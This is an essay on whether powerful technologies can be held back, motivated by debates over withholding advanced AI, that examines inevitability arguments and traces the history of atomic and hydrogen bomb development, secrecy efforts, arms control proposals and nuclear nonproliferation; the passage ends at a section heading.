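# Whether powerful technologies can be held back: the historical record and what it means for AI

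## The claim that whatever can be built will be used

Technological restraint is a decision by a state, company or person not to develop or deploy a technology that they could have and have some reason to want. States have held back some weapons and scientists some lines of research, usually because they feared the consequences and sometimes under a treaty. The subject interests writers on artificial intelligence (AI) because some of them think advanced AI is dangerous enough to withhold. A common reply is that nobody could withhold it, because people eventually build and use every powerful technology they can, and anyone who holds back only lets a rival build it instead. This reply depends on a claim about history, by which people mean quite different things.

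### Three versions of the claim

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave an early and careful version of this claim in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for Fortune magazine. He worried that new techniques, above all nuclear weapons and climate control, had global effects while political units still covered much smaller areas. He dismissed prohibition as a "pseudosolution".

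His first reason was that the parts of technology, and the sciences beneath them, are so interconnected that in the long run only an end to all technological progress would stop one branch. Useful and harmful techniques are also too closely related to separate. He observed that military classification keeps secret work apart from open work for perhaps five years, and a ban would have to last far longer. Because harmful techniques have military value, whoever broke a ban would gain an advantage over those who kept it, so enforcement would have to be worldwide. But an authority able to enforce a ban everywhere could exist only if nations had already settled the disputes that made the ban necessary. He thought the most important reason was that prohibiting invention ran against the whole ethos of the industrial age, and people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

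This argument concerns prohibition as a general remedy, which is narrower than the claim that people use everything they can build. Von Neumann comes closest to that broader claim near the end of the essay, where he writes of climate control and other future dangers that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". (The line that technological possibilities are "irresistible to man", which is attributed to him, does not appear in the essay.) He expected large interventions in the climate within a few decades. Seventy years later, militarily useful weather modification remains unrealised, as *Differential Technology Development* notes. This does not refute von Neumann, because his claim applied only to technologies that had become possible. Testing it therefore requires deciding when a technology counts as feasible.

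In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a more exact version, the technological completion conjecture. It states that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which piles rise first, but the whole box eventually fills if they keep pouring. He expects people to reach a neglected capability either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He allows that the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too hard to achieve with any length of effort, or if people simply never develop a technology that they could have developed.

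The popular version is that if a powerful system is feasible, somebody will deploy it. This drops the qualifications and concerns using a technology rather than obtaining it. A similar claim came up in 2000 in the dispute over a Wired essay by Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had in mind genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might copy themselves, and he thought defensive shields against them were either unachievable or as dangerous as the threat. His model was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, which he explained by the fear that others could easily duplicate the weapons once the United States had done the hard work.

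Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied to Joy that these developments were inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, by a co-founder of the magazine Extropy, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic". Joy himself had already named the main obstacle, which was that companies were developing these technologies for profit and that their civilian and military uses were not clearly separate. In 1945, civilian and military nuclear work could be separated reasonably well, and inspectors could measure radioactivity.

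### What could count against it

Bostrom's conjecture sets no deadline. A capability that nobody has in 2026 may arrive in 2126 or in the year 5000, and either date would be consistent with the conjecture, so no finite delay can refute it. For the same reason, it does not support the claim that a twenty-year pause must fail. Sandberg, who finds the conjecture plausible, illustrates it with very long delays. Centuries passed between Leonardo da Vinci's airscrew and the helicopter, and Charles Babbage's programmable calculator of the 1820s was not built until 1991, although the engineering tolerances of his day would probably have sufficed.

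One can also accept the conjecture and favour restraint. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, the order still matters, because it is better to have a protective technology before the destructive one it guards against. He thinks that trying to halt all invention is hopeless and that a halt would itself be a catastrophe. But he recommends forgoing particular dangerous lines of work, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, which could make bomb material cheaper to produce.

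People use the popular claim to advise against restraint now, so it has to mean more than that every feasible technology will be used eventually. It must mean that somebody will deploy a feasible system within years or decades, which we can check against history. One technology that capable actors could have deployed and had reason to want, but left alone for generations, would refute the universal form. A defender can always answer "not yet", but is then defending only the conjecture about eventual use, and has given up the claim about policy.

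Part of the confusion comes from treating four stages as one: capability, development, deployment and continued use. An actor has a capability when it has the knowledge and means to build something. Development is the research, building and testing. Deployment is putting the technology to its intended use in the world, and continued use is a separate stage because people can stop. Bostrom's conjecture covers only capability, and he adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. Sandberg states the conjecture and then paraphrases it as "If something is doable, eventually somebody will do it", which is a much stronger claim.

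Technologies have stopped at each of these stages. Project West Ford reached deployment before the US government abandoned it. The project put a belt of half a billion copper needles into orbit to secure the country's radio communications. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists it among dozens of cases. Nuclear weapons are harder to place. Nobody has detonated one in war since Nagasaki, but if their intended use is to deter an enemy, the nuclear states use them every day. Whether anyone has held back from using a technology therefore depends on what its intended use was, especially if it is a weapon.

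A delay is restraint that ends, but while the restraint lasts, nobody can tell whether it will be permanent. Maas cites a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, which was a delay by this definition even though about ten generations lived under it. Old cases like this need care. Sandberg, for instance, finds scant evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing, another popular example.

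Maas also counts as delays some cases in which nobody refused anything. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which arrived in 1733, seemingly because nobody had noticed the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The shuttle is evidence that simple inventions can come very late, but not that people can refuse a technology they want. The sawmills are a stranger case, since merely believing in a ban seems to have been enough to deter investors.

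### Competition and the number of actors

The main reason to expect restraint to fail is competition, the reason von Neumann gave. Two rivals may both prefer that neither had a certain weapon, but if each judges that it is better off armed whatever the other does, both will arm. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, learning that a nuclear explosion had a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and that ten more years of study would settle the question. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but might have gone ahead with the test for fear that Hitler would not wait.

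The weak point of the argument is the condition "whatever the other does". Competition does not push an actor towards a technology that endangers its owner as much as its enemy, or that mostly helps weaker rivals who copy it. In Joy's account, the United States decided against biological weapons because it would be safer without them, even though it could build them. Whether competition favours deployment therefore depends in each case on what the competitors believe about the technology.

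The other reason is arithmetic. Suppose that n actors are each able to deploy a technology, that each does so in a given year with probability p, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all of them refrain for a year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one deploys is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With twenty actors and p = 1%, this probability is about 18% in a year. Over ten years the exponent becomes 200 and the probability rises to about 87%, even though each actor is very reluctant. To keep the ten-year figure below 10%, each actor's yearly probability would have to be below about one in 1,900.

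Bostrom argues that as the number of actors grows, the probability that at least one will go ahead approaches one. When the actors share the same goals and differ only in judgement, he and his colleagues call the result the unilateralist's curse, because the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the benefits. A single actor can also break secrecy, as the physicist Leo Szilard found in the 1930s when he tried to keep work on the nuclear chain reaction out of print. Sandberg adds that the wish to build something may belong to only one person or a small group.

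However, the result is very sensitive to the strong assumption that the actors decide independently. In the table, each of the twenty actors has the same 1% average chance of deploying in the first year, and only the correlation between their decisions varies.

| Twenty actors, each with an average 1% chance in the first year | At least one deploys within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
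| They decide independently | 18% | 87% |
| They always decide alike | 1% | 10% |
| Even odds that the technology is worthless to all (p = 0) or attractive to all (p = 2%) | 17% | 49% |

Real actors are somewhere between the first two rows. They read the same intelligence and scientific papers, buy from the same suppliers, sign the same treaties and fear the same retaliation. A taboo, a shared norm that makes a weapon unacceptable whatever its advantage, lowers p for many of them at once. Links between actors can also raise p for all of them, as when each expects the others to deploy soon. The value of p also changes over time, because technologies tend to get cheaper and the number of capable actors tends to grow.

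The formula also gives the chance of a first deployment anywhere, not of general use. Sandberg reviewed many attempts at control, including the largely unsuccessful American export controls on encryption in the 1990s and the worldwide bans on recreational drugs, and concluded that none had been watertight. The ban on chemical weapons fails this severe standard because states and a few individuals have acquired and used them anyway, but by his own account the weapons could be far more widespread than they are.

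### The technologies nobody remembers

The record of things left unbuilt counts against both arguments. Maas lists designs and programmes that states dropped although many people had thought them inevitable. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton weapon with some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive "death dust" without a nuclear explosion. States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of their cost and concern about the risks.

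Maas believes that lists of technologies that were held back are too short. Historians write much more about weapons that armies built and used than about proposals that a committee rejected, and many rejected proposals must have left no public record. He thinks historians also tend to misread the records that do exist, because they assume that a state which declined a technology must have known it would not work and would otherwise have raced to build it. He thinks some of these decisions reflected genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure, and that states have shown more restraint overall than a theory of rational self-interest would predict.

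The direction of this bias is plausible, but its size is unknown. Many of the forgotten proposals were presumably bad ideas, and Maas gives no comparable count of the technologies that states did pursue, so his list can't be used to calculate a rate of restraint. Secrecy can also distort the record in the opposite direction, because a government that publicly renounces a weapon but continues its program in secret looks restrained until someone opens the archives.

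A more damaging objection is that many of these technologies were unpromising. Maas concedes that some states dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Teller's bomb looks like a case of redundancy. As a rule of thumb, the area a nuclear blast destroys grows with the two-thirds power of the yield. A 10-gigaton bomb has ten thousand times the yield of a one-megaton bomb but would destroy only about 460 times the area, so dividing the same yield among smaller weapons would destroy more. Radiological weapons may have had little to offer states that already possessed nuclear bombs. Long-range missiles and in-flight refuelling eventually provided most of the reach that a nuclear aircraft promised, without the need to fly a reactor. None of the three is a convincing example of a state giving up something it badly wanted.

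This objection can go too far. If the only evidence that a technology was unpromising is that nobody built it, the popular claim becomes true by definition. One has to judge the technology's prospects by what the decision-makers knew and believed beforehand. "Unpromising" also covers different reasons for dropping a technology, which should be kept separate. A state shows no restraint when it drops a design because it will not fly, but it does when it drops a workable design because an accident might poison its own citizens. The popular claim rules out this second kind of decision.

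It also matters who abandoned the technology. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. Maas includes this case in his survey, but DARPA's decision did not bind anyone else, and other researchers went on to build much of what the programme had aimed at.

Each historical case therefore needs answers to the same questions: was the technology feasible at the time, who wanted it, who held back, why, and for how long? Feasibility comes first because people can only decline to build what they are able to build. Demand matters because restraint is easy without it; Sandberg attributes the success of the bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand. The reason for holding back affects how long the decision is likely to last, since a government that shelved a project because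 of its cost may revive it when the cost falls.

Blinding laser weapons are prohibited by an international protocol adopted in 1995 and in force since 1998. They were feasible, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, in a statement that Sandberg quotes, described their production and spread as apparently imminent. The states that joined the protocol gave them up before they had reached the battlefield, for the reason the Red Cross gave when it called them "abhorrent". Armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly circumvent the ban. Sandberg also finds that overall interest in blinding lasers appears low. The case therefore counts against the claim that every feasible weapon gets used, but less heavily than it would if the armies that gave these lasers up had badly wanted them.

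## Building the atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939 to 1955

Nuclear weapons fit the popular claim that powerful technologies can't be held back better than almost any other technology. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all tested atomic bombs between 1945 and 1952, and by the end of 1955 the Americans and the Soviets had also tested hydrogen bombs. But at several points people close to the work proposed keeping it secret, putting it under international control or leaving a weapon unbuilt. Many of their papers are now public and show what they proposed and why each proposal failed.

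### Keeping fission out of print

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. If a neutron hitting an atomic nucleus released two more neutrons, those could hit other nuclei, and so on until the material gave off an enormous amount of energy. He feared from the start that this would lead to bombs. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 suggested that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on private papers and interviews, leading British physicists suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the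 time.

News that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that he might later cable to propose withholding publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own uranium experiments but not secrecy. The French took secrecy to be Szilard's private worry and Fermi to be a serious competitor. No cable came for weeks, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

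The Columbia group had found the same thing and had sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then outvoted Fermi, who agreed to ask the journal to delay publication. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. He also thought that American silence would force Joliot-Curie to stop publishing too, because otherwise Columbia could read the French results but the French could not read Columbia's.

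On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full scheme to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the editors would delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists soon promised to back the scheme, a group in Washington doing similar experiments agreed to hold back future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

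Joliot-Curie's group called the proposal to withhold publication "very reasonable" but said it came too late, and he then cabled that he would publish. An American press report had misled the French into thinking that the Washington group had already announced the key result, when it had announced a different and harmless kind of neutron. The French also had sounder reasons to refuse. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep a pact which, as far as they knew, two refugees had started. If someone else published first, they might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected that manuscripts passing between four countries would reach Germany anyway. Weart thinks they might have taken the idea more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

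In April the French published their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and German scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office in Berlin.

Restraint in the spring of 1939 required only that a handful of laboratories delay some papers, but the French refused, and that was enough to end the effort. One refusal becomes more likely as the number of independent actors grows. These laboratories, however, were watching one another, and the French refused partly because they expected others to publish. A successful agreement would have gained time but probably little more, because German scientists had discovered fission and understood what a chain reaction could mean.

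A second attempt to keep the research secret worked. The American government declined to impose secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactor design. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs extremely few, so it could be used to slow the neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. Later that year German physicists got the measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

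In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward making plutonium, without having seen its connection with fission. The resulting protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. Within a few weeks he had established complete but voluntary censorship of American fission research, at a time when France was collapsing and American physicists felt close to war.

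Censorship could hide the carbon measurement much better than it could hide the existence of a large programme. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in American journals, correctly concluded that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. The letter alone probably would not have made a difference, according to the New York Review of Books. Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that a spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb.

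By then secrecy was meant to help win a race. Leo Szilard wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that encouraged the United States to start work on the bomb (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). He was trying to keep the weapon from Germany, and he never proposed that the United States not build it while Germany might succeed.

### Finishing the bomb without a German rival

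The German programme turned out to be small. In 1942 the German army had judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and its scientists went on working mainly towards a reactor. The Allies did not know this. In late November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. In April 1945 the mission captured the last German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

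Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, left at the end of 1944 because the reason he had joined no longer applied. Hardly anyone followed him. In an essay forty years later, he said the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed the project should stop but feared for their careers.

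Fear of a rival started the project, but it continued after the Strasbourg discovery partly because of its momentum, with about two billion dollars committed and more than 100,000 people at work. Its leaders had also had another use for the bomb in mind before then. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might, after mature consideration, use it against Japan. Rotblat also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. To stop, the president would have had to abandon a nearly finished weapon in the middle of a war, and Japan had no comparable programme to give up in return.

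The scientists who objected in 1945 mostly asked for limits on the bomb's use. In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, recommended showing the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. The committee argued that America could not keep its lead through secrecy, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. A panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

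Szilard then collected about seventy signatures on a petition to President Truman, dated 17 July, the day after the first test. The signers asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Truman apparently never saw the petition. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, destroying much of both cities and killing more than 100,000 people.

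### The offer to give up the bomb

After the war, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and in 1946 it proposed a way to give them up. The plan began with a report by a group under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser. The group thought civilian and military nuclear work were hard to separate. Both used the same mines and reactors for most of the process, so inspectors visiting national plants would have to guess what the owners intended. Joy, however, remembers the two as fairly easy to separate in this period.

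The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving harmless research to individual countries. Inspectors would not have to judge a country's intentions, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant run by a country would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its own soil, it would still need time to make weapons, so other countries would have warning.

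Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, took it to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added a provision that violators would face certain punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. Acheson objected to this change. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the plan's order by banning the weapons first and setting up international controls afterward.

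| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States gives up | It shares its knowledge in stages, then stops making bombs and disposes of its stock once the system of control works | It destroys its stock within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| What the Soviet Union gives up | It opens its territory to surveys, hands its mines and plants to the authority and renounces its own bomb | It renounces its own bomb, with arrangements for inspection to follow |
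| Punishment of violators | No veto | The veto remains |

Each government wanted the other to move first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection and stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, with no fixed date for disposing of them. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have destroyed its only advantage in return for a promise it could not yet check. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb, and his spies had already obtained much of the knowledge the Americans were offering to share. The Americans kept making bombs and tested two in the Pacific in July 1946. At the end of that year, the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

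Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. Keeping the veto would have removed one Soviet objection, but Stalin would still have had to let foreigners run part of Soviet industry, and Truman would still have had to give up the bomb before he could be sure of Soviet behaviour. The plan did contain a sound idea about verification, that checking whether countries are keeping an agreement is easier when the activity it forbids has no peaceful purpose. The hydrogen bomb came much closer to meeting that condition than the atomic bomb did.

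### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most officials in Washington reacted as if this were a great surprise, although atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years. Some then demanded a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. The Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium until its nuclei fused, which would release far more energy.

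The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its scientific advisers on the General Advisory Committee about the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, with Oppenheimer as chairman. Eight of its nine members attended, and none supported an all-out effort to build the Super. They objected only to that weapon, and recommended more production of bomb material, atomic weapons for the battlefield, and work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

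The committee gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, if the country made an imaginative and concerted effort. Only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power, because making it bigger just meant adding cheap deuterium. The majority estimated that it would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs but damage only 20 to 100 times the area, since the area damaged grows as the two-thirds power of the energy. The committee could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar. Its particular use was to devastate a vast area with one bomb, which meant killing civilians in huge numbers.

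Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority annex recommending that the United States commit itself without conditions not to build the weapon. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. The Russians might build one anyway, but the six argued that an American programme would not deter them. They added that if the Soviet Union ever used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs.

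Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to refuse to develop it and to invite other countries to make the same pledge. Even without inspectors, they wrote, other countries could very probably detect a test by physical means. The full committee had observed that the only way to establish whether a Super worked was to explode one, and it knew of no peaceful use for it. A state could therefore cheat by doing theoretical and design work in secret, but it was unlikely to obtain a weapon it could trust without a test that would expose it.

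The historian David Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that the American system for detecting distant nuclear tests was ready just in time for the Soviet explosion of 1949, which might otherwise have remained secret.

The majority's opposition may have been less firm than its annex suggests. In the transcript of his 1954 security hearing, printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer agreed under questioning that the annex opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort. But he also said the committee had told the commissioners that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

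### Truman's decision and the tests

Lilienthal, by now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and most of the commissioners sided with their advisers. The physicist Herbert York (1975) sets out the case for building the hydrogen bomb in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Teller, the commissioner Lewis Strauss, Senator Brien McMahon and others argued that the Soviet Union would certainly build the weapon eventually, and that if the United States did not, it would be choosing to become a second-class power at best. They also held that developing it was morally no different from developing any other weapon. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to proceed. Holloway attributes the advocates' victory to their argument that the Soviet Union might already be ahead.

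Nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb when Truman gave the order. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that theoretical work during 1950 had proved every important point of the American programme wrong. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, in which a small fission explosion could set off a fusion explosion of almost any size. Truman therefore chose a research programme that might have failed, and the advisers who opposed it were more optimistic about its prospects than the early designs justified.

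The tests followed quickly. The design matters as much as the yield, because a very large fission bomb can match a small fusion weapon.

| Date | Test | Yield in megatons of TNT | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | American, "Mike" | 10 | Teller-Ulam design, a bulky prototype |
| November 1952 | American, "King" | 0.5 | Fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet, "layer cake" | Almost 0.5 | A large fission charge igniting a small amount of fusion fuel |
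| 1 March 1954 | American, "Bravo" | 15 | Teller-Ulam design, adaptable for aircraft |
| November 1955 | Soviet | 1.6 | Soviet equivalent of the Teller-Ulam design, dropped from a bomber |

The 1953 Soviet yield comes from Wellerstein and Geist's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017), and the 1955 yield comes from the physicist Richard Garwin (2021). Restricted Data's *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) explains that Soviet engineers designed the 1955 bomb for 3 megatons but tested it at half strength to limit fallout and other difficulties. People who count the 1953 "layer cake" as a true hydrogen bomb conclude that the Soviet Union was less than a year behind the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) compares bombs of the same type and puts the gap at three years.

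### Whether the United States could have waited

York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to calculate the risk of taking the committee's advice. He assumed that the United States would have given up the Super while improving its fission bombs, and that the Soviet Union would have ignored this example and kept working on its own hydrogen bomb.

In York's scenario, the Soviet Union still explodes the layer cake in August 1953. The United States detects the test and starts a crash programme of its own, but the explosion changes little because the Americans already have a fission bomb at least as powerful. In reality, 33 months passed between Truman's order and the Mike test, and the same interval counted from August 1953 ends in the spring of 1956. York expected the Americans to be somewhat faster, because they would have had better computers, several more years of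 theory, and data from the booster test. He put the first American superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have tested its superbomb in November 1955, as it actually did, and the United States would have been somewhere between two months ahead and five months behind. Building an arsenal typically takes several more years after a first test, and the Americans had more capacity to make weapons. York thought it most likely that the Soviet test would have been delayed until 1957 or 1958, because Soviet designers would not have known from Mike that a much better design existed and could not have studied its fallout for clues.

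Evidence from Russia has weakened York's case for that delay. Holloway reports the findings of German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons designer who worked from the Soviet leadership's papers. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, set off Soviet interest by passing on early American ideas about the Super. The Soviet team pursued the design he described, which did not work, until early 1954, when it found its own version of the Teller-Ulam idea. The team apparently learned nothing of technical interest from Mike.

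The Mike test may still have hurried the Soviet designers along. Goncharov found that Truman's decision and the Mike and Bravo tests all made the Soviet effort more urgent. A *Research note* published in *International Security* during the Cold War had instead attributed Soviet choices to internal pressures, observing that Soviet writers did not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus. Goncharov's documents are better evidence than what Soviet authors felt able to publish, but they also show that the Soviet programme began before Truman's order. York's worst plausible case therefore looks more likely than he supposed, but his main conclusion still holds because he thought the United States would have been secure even in that case.

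York did not work through a harder case for his argument, in which Soviet designers skipped the layer cake. Holloway notes that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before the test of August 1953. Without that test, the first warning might have been a true superbomb in 1955, and an American programme starting then at the actual pace would not have succeeded until 1958. York could still have replied, as the majority argued in 1949, that hundreds of atomic bombs were a sufficient deterrent. A president who accepted that would have seen little military risk in waiting, but waiting would have been harder for one who believed that allies and enemies would judge him by the size of the largest bomb.

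McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued that a different opportunity was missed in 1952. He was then secretary to a panel of consultants on disarmament under Oppenheimer, which suggested postponing Mike and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. This was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed. Each side could have watched for the other's tests from a distance, so neither would have had to admit inspectors. If the Soviet Union had tested first, the Americans could have gone ahead with a design that was nearly ready. The administration rejected the delay, and Mike went off three days before the presidential election.

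Andrei Sakharov, who had designed the layer cake and later became a dissident, thought an American pause would not have stopped the Soviet bomb programme. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, the police chief who oversaw the programme, would have seen any pause as either a trick or stupidity, and would have pressed on in both cases. A reviewer in The Independent, writing about Holloway's work, also called the idea that American restraint might have halted the race "hollow", because Soviet research had its own momentum.

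Sakharov's first-hand testimony is strong evidence against Bundy's hope of an agreement in 1952. It weakens York's argument much less, because York had already assumed that the Soviet Union would not reciprocate. Sakharov was also describing particular leaders, including Stalin and Beria. Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors had Beria arrested that June. York thought that a few years' delay might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms, although he put the chance of success at much less than even. The evidence that the United States could safely have waited is therefore much stronger than the evidence that waiting would have kept the hydrogen bomb from being built.

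Truman and his advisers could not see these Soviet papers. They knew that the Soviet Union had built its own atomic bomb, and they had to guess at the rest. To hold back in 1950, Truman would have had to trust that America's existing weapons were enough and defend that judgement to a Congress alarmed by the Soviet test. In October 1961, two years before the first treaty limiting nuclear tests, the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb.

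## Limits on nuclear weapons since 1945: spread, testing and use

The United States and the Soviet Union kept enlarging their arsenals long after the first hydrogen bombs. But most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, nuclear testing has almost stopped, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. These outcomes may have different causes. For example, one government may decline to build a bomb because an ally protects it, while another may stop testing because its laboratories already have the data they need.

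### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the weapons at some point in the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), an annual assessment by a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists them as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

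Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and his figure described what might happen if diplomacy failed. Some of those countries would also have found a bomb very hard to build, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure how many held back. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that acquiring nuclear technology is much easier than making it work. Governments transferred sensitive nuclear technology to other countries at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success.

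His main example is A. Q. Khan, who took plans for uranium centrifuges from the European company Urenco to Pakistan. (A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb.) The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had abandoned the design. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler machine to pursue it. By one estimate, this took Pakistan six years, while countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average. Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Because its customers all used the same parts, Western intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory to Libya. North Korea got centrifuges working, but its first bomb, in 2006, used plutonium.

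Technical difficulty explains Libya's failure to build nuclear weapons much better than it explains why Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany didn't build them. The latter five all explored nuclear weapons and had strong industries. Montgomery thinks a lack of clear motivation did much to stop them going further, though he admits that motivation is hard to study.

### The treaty and its inspectors

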